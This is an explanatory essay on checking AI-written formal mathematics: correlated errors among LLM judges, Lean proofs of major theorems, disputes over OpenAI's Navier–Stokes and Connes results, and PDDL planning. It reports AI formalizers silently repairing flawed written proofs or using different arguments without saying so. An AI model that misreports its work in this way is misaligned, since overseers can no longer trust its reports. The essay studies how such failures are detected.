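When judges accept a statement as faithful, the usual answer to the objection is to use several judges. As with proof checkers, the gain depends on the judges making unrelated mistakes. If they do, two judges that each miss 10 per cent of unfaithful statements would both miss only 1 per cent.

The evidence suggests that language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but pairs of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that each miss 10 per cent of bad statements would both miss about 6 per cent, so the second would catch less than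 half of the bad statements that the first missed.

Larger panels don't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and their votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Unanimous verdicts agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent votes would be expected to agree 99.99 per cent of the time. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), two models from different companies both misjudged 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

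Choosing very different judges somewhat reduces the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open ones. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models (91.5 against 93.3 per cent), because the small models made more mistakes.

Most of these studies concern everyday language or general questions, but Zhang and colleagues' results for Lean are consistent with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and they warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation. Adding a different kind of check looks more promising than adding another judge. Back-translation caught 13 of the 17 real errors from the DLMF project, and adding the numerical and vacuity checks raised the total to 15, although 17 cases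 are too few to measure how independent the checks are.

### How much reading the checks save

Suppose a library has 1,000 statements, 100 of them unfaithful, and the checks perform as they did in Mei and Douglas's test:

| Method | Statements flagged for review | Statements accepted without review | Errors among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | about 249 | about 751 | about 10 (1.3%) |
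| All checks together | about 504 | about 496 | about 2 (0.3%) |

With all the checks, people would read half the library and could rely on the other half much more than before. Using one judge instead would reduce their reading to a quarter of the library but leave about five times as many errors.

These figures may be too favourable, since most errors in the test were planted. The combined method missed 2 of the 17 real errors. At that rate, about 12 of the accepted statements, or 2.3 per cent, would still contain errors. That may be tolerable in a library whose users will notice and correct mistakes, but a person still needs to read any theorem on which an important decision depends.

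## AI-written theorems and how much of them a person must read

How much a person must read depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but checking the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. AI systems completed Lean proofs of both between August and October 2026. In October, OpenAI also released hundreds of less famous results at once.

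### What OpenAI released

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by the internal model behind its Navier–Stokes solution, along with a short announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers deal with 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that the model attempted. OpenAI presents 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

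People have quoted several different percentages for how much of this Lean has checked. They are easy to confuse, because some refer to papers, some to problems and some to theorems:

| Unit | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 722 | About 45% have some Lean code |
| Problems | 372 | 42% have a complete Lean proof |
| Theorems with Lean code | 290 | In about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem |

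The figures for papers and theorems come from Xena, and those for problems from Leech and colleagues.

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science and related papers in the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean code "could have issues". OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

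### Four questions about a Lean file

Xena lists four questions to ask before accepting that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Which axioms does the proof use?
4. Do other checkers accept it?

Checking that a Lean statement means the same as the one in the paper takes a reader who knows both mathematics and Lean. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it, even though the statement itself compiles.

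Compiling a short file is easy, but compiling a long one can be very hard. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files, and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that even on that machine, the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

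The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends listing the axioms of every proof. The list also exposes gaps, because an author can skip a proof by writing "sorry" in its place, which then appears among the axioms. A normal mathematical proof uses at most three axioms, which let Lean treat equivalent statements as equal, group related objects into classes, and choose an element from any non-empty collection.

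These answers can change from one version of Lean to the next. When Artificial Wasteland applied the four questions to its 26 files, two no longer compiled in the newest release. Eight theorems in the other files now listed the axiom of choice, which the website's pages did not mention. In a one-line proof about even numbers, for example, the newer Lean fills in a routine step with a different library fact, whose proof uses choice. The change does no harm, because the theorem means what it meant before and choice is one of the three normal axioms. But a published list of axioms is accurate only for the version of Lean that produced it.

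People already use other checkers for important results. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how people used con-leche to recheck an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

The comparator tool can check everything except whether the theorem in the trusted file matches the one in the paper. If the file contains the wrong theorem, comparator will still confirm a valid proof of it. According to its page on Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, a user can also give it a list of permitted axioms and turn on nanoda as a second checker.

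### Papers that contain more than the Lean proof

In roughly 38 cases, the Lean code leaves out the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said the code included it, and Xena suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished. Paper 194, for example, presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. Xena calls the corollary an impressive achievement on its own, but a reader who wants to rely on the full conjecture has to check the rest of the paper by hand.

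The papers on exotic spheres, dated 4 December 2026, differ from their Lean proof in another way. They concern spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. For example, the function y = x³ matches each real number with exactly one real number, and both the function and its inverse, the cube root, are continuous. But the graph of the cube root is vertical at 0, so this match is not smooth in both directions. The real numbers also have a match that is smooth in both directions, which sends each number to itself. An exotic sphere has no such match with the ordinary sphere. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that no exotic sphere exists, so one example is enough to disprove it.

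Lean has checked a proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof uses only the standard axioms and has no gaps. The six papers contain further results, including that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but OpenAI's notes on the release state that the Lean proof doesn't cover them.

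The lead paper tells the spheres apart with a tool called Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof does so by counting mathematical objects called monopoles. The Lean proof therefore shows that the conjecture is false even if the paper's argument has a mistake. But it doesn't check the paper's method, so mathematicians who want to use that method on other spaces will have to read the paper.

### Lines read and lines checked

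About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are automatically generated boilerplate. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities to the AI agents but wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the tool comparator confirmed that this statement matches the one in Mathlib. A sceptical reader has to check only that line and Mathlib's definitions of whole numbers and powers.

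The proof also contains 29,511 theorems that the agents stated themselves. Nobody has to read these to trust the final result, because a false statement can't be proved, and if a theorem is too weak, the later steps that need it will fail. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. These checks saved effort but didn't make the final theorem any more reliable.

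Anyone who wants to use one of these theorems for another purpose does have to read its Lean statement. The code includes well-known results by Mazur, Ribet, and Langlands and Tunnell, but only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem requires. A mathematician who cited "Mazur's theorem" from this code without reading the statement could easily assume that it covers more cases than it does.

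The formal proof removed little doubt about Fermat's Last Theorem, since Buzzard was already 99.9 per cent sure that the published proof was right. A formal proof would have been more useful in 1993, because Lean would not have accepted the critical gap in Andrew Wiles's first version. Several mathematicians spent two months checking that version before a reviewer's question exposed the gap, which took another year to repair.

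For new results, the reduction in reading is more immediate. One of the October papers proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, proved a month later, is a stronger result for this function. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for tricks.

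The classification of finite simple groups requires much more reading. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

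This formalization turned up problems in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and errors in tables, but in 34 places Axiom had to depart notably from the published record. The most substantial departure involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the Lean proof establishes in a different way.

Stating the theorem in Lean requires a definition of each sporadic group, and Mathlib lacks most of them. The file with the statement therefore draws on more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Lean's manual warns that a successful check is meaningful only if library authors have confirmed that their theorems mean what people take them to mean.

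Some statements are longer still. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open Millennium Prize problem, takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which doesn't yet have all the concepts the conjecture involves.

| Theorem or conjecture | Lines to read, beyond Mathlib | Lines of proof that Lean checked |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 | about 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 5,600 | about 43.1 million |
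| Hodge conjecture | over 10,000 | none |

For the classification, Lean checked about 43 million lines, and a person has to read 5,600 lines of definitions, a ratio of about 7,700 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the saving, because Lean code spells out steps that mathematicians skip, and nobody would have read all of it anyway. The original proof is a fairer comparison, at 15,000 pages. At 50 lines to a page, the definitions fill 112 pages, less than 1 per cent of that length. The real saving is probably smaller than this suggests, because a single wrong symbol in a definition can change the theorem, so people have to read definitions more slowly than most proofs.

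Learning to read Lean doesn't take long. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) estimates that about 10 hours of classes were enough to check confidently that AI had formalized Taylor's own papers correctly, even though Taylor was probably the worst student in the class. But Taylor already knew exactly what those papers were supposed to prove. To check a formalization of the sporadic groups, a reader would need to know 26 unusual constructions equally well.

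Shared libraries reduce how much a person must read, since many theorems can use the same definitions. One of Taylor's collaborators maintains such a library for their field, and Buzzard is adding basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib. Anthropic's code can't yet serve this purpose because, as Anthropic acknowledges, it is not in a form that Mathlib would accept.

### When a proof is evidence about its own statement

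Even if nobody has checked the definitions behind the classification, Buzzard considers Axiom's proof "by far the strongest evidence" that the formal statement is right. A proof checker doesn't test whether a statement means what it is supposed to mean, but many mistakes in a statement would make it false and therefore impossible to prove.

Whether a proof should make people more confident in a statement depends on what kinds of mistakes are likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 1,000 formal statements, of which 90 per cent are faithful. A prover then proves 20 per cent of the faithful ones, which is 180. The table shows how the result varies with the share of unfaithful statements that it proves:

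| Share of unfaithful statements proved | Unfaithful statements proved | Faithful share of all proved statements |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 180 of 260, or 69% |
| 20% | 20 | 180 of 200, or 90% |
| 2% | 2 | 180 of 182, or 99% |

A proof should make a reader trust a statement less if most mistakes make statements easier to prove, but it is excellent evidence that the statement is faithful if most mistakes make statements false. It makes no difference when faithful and unfaithful statements get proved equally often. The odds that a proved statement is faithful are the original odds, here 9 to 1, multiplied by the proof rate for faithful statements divided by the proof rate for unfaithful ones. In the top row this gives 9 × 20/80, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69 per cent chance that the statement is faithful.

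The audit of ProofNet in *Ground False* suggests what a real mix of mistakes looks like. A perfect prover would prove the 263 entries that are not false. Of these, 163 (62 per cent) are faithful to the textbook, compared with 44 per cent of all the entries. A proof therefore makes a statement more likely to be faithful, but more than a third of the proved theorems would still differ from the textbook's. With an ordinary prover, the faithful share might be lower, because many of the weakened statements would be easier to prove than the faithful ones.

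A much smaller theorem has the same form as the classification: every prime number below 12 is 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. If someone leaves 7 off the list by mistake, the theorem becomes false and nobody can prove it. But if someone adds 9, the theorem is still true and provable, because it doesn't require every number on the list to be prime. If someone adds "or any odd number", the theorem also remains true, but it is much easier to prove and gives very little information.

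Similarly, suppose an error in Tau Ceti made the definition of one sporadic group describe some other group. The real sporadic group would then be missing from the list, and the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. Axiom's proof is therefore very strong evidence that the list is complete.

The proof is weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra. If a definition were loose enough to admit groups that don't belong, the theorem would still be true. A very loose definition would probably have allowed a short proof, whereas the proof by Axiom's agents took 43.1 million lines. But Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents followed the original proof from a plan people had given them, so they might not have looked for a shortcut.

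More proofs can help rule out extra groups. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups separately and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. If someone proves that the definitions in Tau Ceti describe the same groups as Höhn's, an error in any of those 15 would have to be present in both versions. The other 11, including the largest, the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, would still need a careful reader or another independent construction.

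The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture has no comparable support, because nobody has proved it. People could test its definitions on special cases that mathematicians have already settled.

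## Disputes over the Navier–Stokes and Connes rigidity proofs

The written proof published alongside a formal proof may be a different argument that nobody has verified, even when Lean has accepted the formal proof and people have read the formal statement carefully. A dispute about the best-known AI proof of 2026 mainly concerns this problem.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". This means a fluid obeying the equations can reach infinite speed at some point, which no real fluid does. Whether this can happen in three dimensions was a Millennium Prize problem. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem and that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Scientific American wrote that the check "all but guarantees its correctness".

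OpenAI published both a paper in English and a Lean proof. Lean certifies that solutions of the three-dimensional equations for an incompressible fluid can blow up in a finite time. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two proofs in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that the Lean check gives no assurance about the written proof, because the two proofs use different arguments.

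OpenAI describes its code as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper. This description is true of the main theorem, but a reader could easily take it to cover every lemma, and at least two steps in the Lean code don't match the paper's.

### Four derivatives on paper and five in Lean

The simpler mismatch concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about a function F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined). F averages to zero, and the task is to find a function φ whose rate of change in one fixed direction equals F. The lemma bounds the size of φ and its derivatives in terms of the size of F and its derivatives. In the paper, bounding m derivatives of φ requires m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5 and is therefore weaker, so Lean has not certified the lemma as the paper states it.

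The extra derivative comes from a different way of making a series converge. A smooth function on the torus is a sum of waves, each with a frequency given by two whole numbers, k₁ and k₂. Finding φ involves dividing the size of each wave by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This number is never zero for the waves in question, but it can be close to zero, as with the frequencies (5, −2), where it is about 0.07, and (12, −5), where it is about −0.03. If s is the length of the pair (k₁, k₂), the division can enlarge a wave by a factor roughly proportional to s. Each derivative of φ multiplies the wave by s again, while each derivative of F known to be bounded allows a division by s.

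With m + 4 derivatives of F, a wave therefore contributes at most about sᵐ × s ÷ sᵐ⁺⁴, or 1/s³. The table compares this with the alternatives:

| Derivatives of F | Limit on each wave's contribution | Sum over all waves |
|---|---|---|
| m + 3 | 1/s² | infinite |
| m + 4 (the paper) | 1/s³ | finite |
| m + 5 (Lean) | 1/s⁴ | finite |

The Lean proof reuses a general lemma that always takes four derivatives to make its series converge, so the proof needs a fifth to compensate for the division. The paper's shorter calculation is also sound, so the estimate with four derivatives is true, but a reader has to do the calculation to confirm this because the Lean check doesn't establish it.

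The other mismatch involves the method of proof as well as the bound. It occurs in an argument that two solutions of the same fluid problem must have the same velocity. One step bounds an integral involving the difference between the two solutions' pressures. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference in velocity, while the bound in Lean also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues explain that the paper's bound can't be derived from the one in Lean.

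The paper relies here on a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof needs only a special case that is much easier to prove, which may be why the AI used it. Lean's result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than at almost every moment, as in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about both places, and it described each mismatch in under three and a half minutes. They had told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show that a model would find such mismatches unprompted. They write that checking the mismatches by hand was delicate and very time-consuming. They expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, but they have examined it only briefly.

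### How a wrong proof becomes a right one

A toy example from the same paper shows that a successful formalization can reveal little about the text it started from. The claim is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written "proof" relies on factoring the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since the original expression is 1 at x = 0 but the factored one is −1. The second step is also wrong, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), does prove the claim.

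Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT the wrong proof and asked for a Lean version that compiles. ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorization, and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that the formalization had succeeded could conclude that the written proof was right. In another test, the written proof was correct, but ChatGPT replaced its main step, a change of coordinates, with a more direct argument.

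An AI system that has to produce a Lean proof typically uses the written proof as a guide and revises its code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks only the code, so it can't detect where the code departs from the written proof. If the written proof contains a real error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. Such repairs are useful when the goal is to prove the theorem, but a system that doesn't report them is unreliable for finding errors in the written proof.

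*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests this behaviour systematically by altering written proofs of problems from two benchmarks, miniF2F and MATH-500. Some alterations rephrase the whole proof in a different style, which should not affect whether the formal version is correct. Others change a single value, symbol or step, sometimes introducing an error, and a faithful formal version has to reproduce the change. All seven recent models tested were sensitive to rephrasing and mostly failed to reproduce the small changes. Cornish and colleagues found a similar tendency when they gave models single false steps to translate.

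A reviewer could test a particular system the same way, by planting an error in a written proof and asking the system to formalize it. If the system returns a valid Lean proof without mentioning the error, its success in formalizing the original text is little evidence that the original was correct.

Translating a whole text faithfully is much harder than proving its main theorem by any available route. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who read the output and disputed the announcement. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book in which Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements as formalized, and reported that none of them was accurate.

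### Whether faithful translation is impossible

Bastounis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. They prove that one part of the task, resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose, is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop, and no program can do this in every case.

Their proof uses an imaginary textbook with an endless list of polynomial equations, each containing a number n and several unknowns. The textbook's author picks one equation, defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(N + 1). The author then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if N does. For the equation x + y = n, there is no such N, because every n has the solution x = n and y = 0.

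A careless translation into Lean hides this problem, because Lean's usual function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In the example, N becomes 0 and r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the identity even though the textbook's r does not exist.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for equations with at least nine unknowns besides n, no program can decide in every case whether N exists, even with a perfect solver for the halting problem. More elaborate definitions of N lead to problems at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy, a standard scale for problems that no program can solve completely.

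They summarize the result by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem", but the comparison covers only problems on a scale that extends this hierarchy. The result also requires the translator to always either give a faithful translation or declare that none is possible.

The theorem shows that every general method fails on some text, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular text. Its practical consequences are therefore much weaker than the summary suggests. For example, a one-line argument shows that x + y = n always has a solution. Similarly, engineers routinely prove that particular programs stop, although no method works for all programs.

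A translator can also abstain, as FOL-Proof does when a sentence is too complex for it. The theorem doesn't rule out a system that translates only when it can establish that every object in the text exists.

A translator also may not have to know that N exists. In 1905, Russell proposed that a sentence such as "the smallest such n is even" means "there is a smallest such n, and it is even". Read this way, the textbook's remark has a faithful translation whether or not N exists, and a program can write it without finding out. If N does not exist, the formal statement is false and Lean will reject any proof of it. The only difficulty is then finding out whether the statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed no program can do in every case. Bastounis and colleagues instead treat the remark as untranslatable when N does not exist, so their conclusion depends on a contested view of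 what such sentences mean.

The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, since "four more derivatives" is not ambiguous. The Lean proof uses five because it follows a different argument from the paper's, and it did not need to follow the same one to pass the kernel.

### The Connes rigidity dispute

Bastounis and colleagues agree with OpenAI about what Lean proved. A dispute that began a month earlier is about whether a Lean theorem concerns the right mathematical objects.

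On 1 August, OpenAI released ten mathematical results. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, its model wrote a Lean proof of each one after the manuscripts were ready. One result disproves a conjecture by Alain Connes about groups and their von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators that one can build from any group.

Different groups can have the same von Neumann algebra. For example, the numbers 0 to 3, added as on a four-hour clock, form a group with the same algebra as the group of four pairs of binary digits, added without carrying. The groups are different because any pair of digits added to itself gives zero, while on the clock 1 + 1 = 2.

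Connes conjectured that this can't happen if a group meets two conditions. The first, called ICC, is that the group is infinite and every element x except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements gxg⁻¹ for all g in the group (Weisstein, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*). The second, Kazhdan's property (T), is a kind of rigidity. The main difference between OpenAI's counterexample and the clock example is that OpenAI's groups are supposed to meet both conditions. In OpenAI's basic pair, too, only one group has an element that must be combined with itself four times to give the identity (Zhou, 2026, *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*).

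J. L. Nielsen soon objected that one of OpenAI's groups meets neither condition. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* that Nielsen traced the argument through 37,000 lines of Lean and suggested three possible explanations. The Lean definition of property (T) might differ from Kazhdan's, the proof might apply to only part of the group, or the group in the code might not be the one in OpenAI's written description. Nielsen conceded that every statement in the code might be correctly proved. Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, and the abstract quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) concludes that the conjecture "remains open".

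Lean accepted both OpenAI's proof and a formal version of the argument against it. If both are valid, they can't be about the same formal objects, so someone has to compare the definitions in the two files with OpenAI's written description.

Neither OpenAI nor any specialist in operator algebras appears to have answered Nielsen directly, so the dispute about OpenAI's groups remains unresolved. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, an OpenAI spokesperson takes responsibility for the correctness of all ten results but does not discuss this one. Zhou, whose paper is in this field, describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties.

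The conjecture is false even if Nielsen is right about those groups, because other counterexamples exist. Zhou found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft of the proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, on Anthropic's website, gives another counterexample, which consists of a textbook example of a group with property (T) and a slightly twisted version of it.

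### When an overseer needs the reasons

Someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof once it passes Xena's four questions. As with the exotic spheres, anyone who wants to reuse the paper's methods or lemmas still has to check the paper. For instance, Lemma 8.6 as stated in the paper applies to a function with only m + 4 bounded derivatives, but the Lean version does not.

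In engineering, the same gap could be dangerous. Suppose an AI system proves in Lean that a controller never lets a boiler overheat, and explains that this is because a valve always opens in time. If the proof depends instead on a limit on the fuel supply, the controller is safe but the explanation is wrong. An engineer who believes the explanation might remove the fuel limit as unnecessary. The proof would no longer apply to the altered boiler, but the engineer might not realize that a new one was needed.

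Bastounis and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics. People wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because they hoped its methods would solve other problems. If mathematicians accepted a flawed written proof because a different Lean proof had passed, they would learn the wrong methods, and the flawed proof could end up in the training data of later models.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, raises a broader objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Friedman accepts theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". The essay draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists a claim until compelled to accept it. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical sceptic, but people who do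 the doubting themselves also come to understand the claim. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why it can't. People who read only that Lean has accepted a proof miss this experience, and by Friedman's standard they don't yet know that the theorem is true.

By that standard, mathematicians would know few of the results they rely on, because they use many published theorems without working through the proofs. Trust in Lean also differs from trust in an expert's word, because anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check, and can use a different checker. Friedman's argument gives little reason to doubt a theorem whose statement people have read, but it explains why an overseer might still want a proof that a person can follow.

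One way to get such an argument is to write a new explanation from the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check the explanation against both the Lean proof and the original paper. An overseer who just wants a correct explanation can skip the second check, which matters only for judging the paper. The overseer also knows that every step in the Lean proof is valid, though a proof with millions of lines would need drastic condensing.

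Publishers could also say where the two proofs differ. OpenAI did this in December for its result on exotic spheres. GeekRadar reports that a note on the scope of the Lean proof describes the different method it uses. When a paper's individual lemmas matter, its authors could state each one in Lean exactly as it appears in the text and link the two versions. A reader could then see the five in place of the four in Lemma 8.6 by comparing two short statements instead of searching the code for the closest match.

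## Plans computed from a problem description that a model wrote

Automated planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It offers a test of formal descriptions that mathematics doesn't have, because a robot that follows a plan for the wrong task may visibly do something wrong. When a Lean proof establishes the wrong theorem, the mistake goes unnoticed until someone reads the statement.

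### States, actions and goals

A classical planning problem describes a simplified world in which every fact is either true or false. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end.

Take a laboratory robot that can carry a sample from a fridge to a bench. It has five actions:

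| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | robot at fridge, hand empty, fridge shut | fridge open | fridge shut |
| Take | robot at fridge, hand empty, fridge open, sample in fridge | robot holds sample | sample in fridge, hand empty |
| Shut | robot at fridge, fridge open | fridge shut | fridge open |
| Go | robot at fridge | robot at bench | robot at fridge |
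| Put down | robot at bench, robot holds sample | sample on bench, hand empty | robot holds sample |

Taking action a in state s leads to the state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), where del(a) is the set of facts that a makes false and add(a) is the set it makes true. All other facts stay the same. A plan is a list of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds after the last one.

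The standard notation for such problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998. It divides a description into two files. The domain file contains the rules of the world, which are the kinds of facts and the actions. The problem file contains one particular task, with its objects, initial state and goal. For the robot, the main lines of the problem file are:

```
(:init (robot-at fridge) (hand-empty) (in-fridge sample) (fridge-shut))
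(:goal (and (on-bench sample) (fridge-shut)))
```

A fact missing from the initial state counts as false, but a fact missing from the goal may end up either true or false.

A planner reads both files and searches for a plan. The number of possible states doubles with each added fact, so planners such as Fast Downward estimate how far each state is from the goal and first try those that seem closest. For the fridge task, the shortest plan is to open the fridge, take the sample, shut the fridge, go to the bench and put the sample down.

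A separate program named VAL checks finished plans. It starts from the initial state, applies the actions one by one, and reports an error if an action's preconditions don't hold or the last state doesn't meet the goal. The plan serves as a proof and VAL as the proof checker, so nobody has to trust whoever found the plan. But if a planner reports that no plan exists, VAL has nothing to check and people have to trust the planner.

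### What the language model writes

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a person wrote the domain file once for each type of task. GPT-4 then turned each English request into a problem file, the planner Fast Downward found a plan, and GPT-4 translated the plan back into English. This method solved 90 per cent of 20 block-stacking tasks, while GPT-4 on its own found correct plans for at most 30 per cent. Without one worked example of a problem file for GPT-4 to follow, the method solved no tasks in any of seven domains.

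Most of the remaining failures came from missing initial facts. In a floor-painting domain, for instance, GPT-4 left out which tiles are next to each other, so the robots had no way to reach them. The planner then found no plan, which at least showed that something was wrong.

Other systems have the model write the domain file too. This saves an expert's time, but one wrong precondition for an action can spoil every plan that uses that action.

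In a third design, LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes the plan itself. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which outside programs, called critics, either accept the plan or list its faults, and the model tries again. With VAL as the critic, the system solved 82 per cent of block-stacking tasks within 15 rounds, and 70 per cent of delivery tasks. It solved only about 10 per cent of the block-stacking tasks when the researchers disguised them with misleading names.

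People take no part in this loop because correcting every draft would take too much of their time. An expert approves the action rules once per domain, and a user helps complete the description of each problem. Every resulting plan has passed VAL, so it is correct relative to those rules and that description.

The claim in the paper's title is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new tasks that were already in PDDL and checked every answer with VAL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini still solved 231 after the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. Classical planners need much less computation, typically solving a task within seconds on a single processor core.

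A strong model may gain little from handing the search to a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that on PlanBench, an older benchmark, GPT-5.4 did much better with PDDL and a planner than without, but Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of the tasks either way. The PDDL files are useful for oversight even if the model can plan without them, because a person can read the goal and a program can check a long plan against it.

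### A fridge left open

Suppose someone tells the robot to move the sample from the fridge to the bench and leave the fridge shut. The model writes the correct domain file and initial state, but gives only `(on-bench sample)` as the goal. This is an easy mistake because the initial state already lists the fridge as shut.

The planner returns a plan with four steps instead of five:

| After this step | Robot | Sample | Fridge |
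|---|---|---|---|
| Start | at fridge, hand empty | in fridge | shut |
| 1. Open | at fridge, hand empty | in fridge | open |
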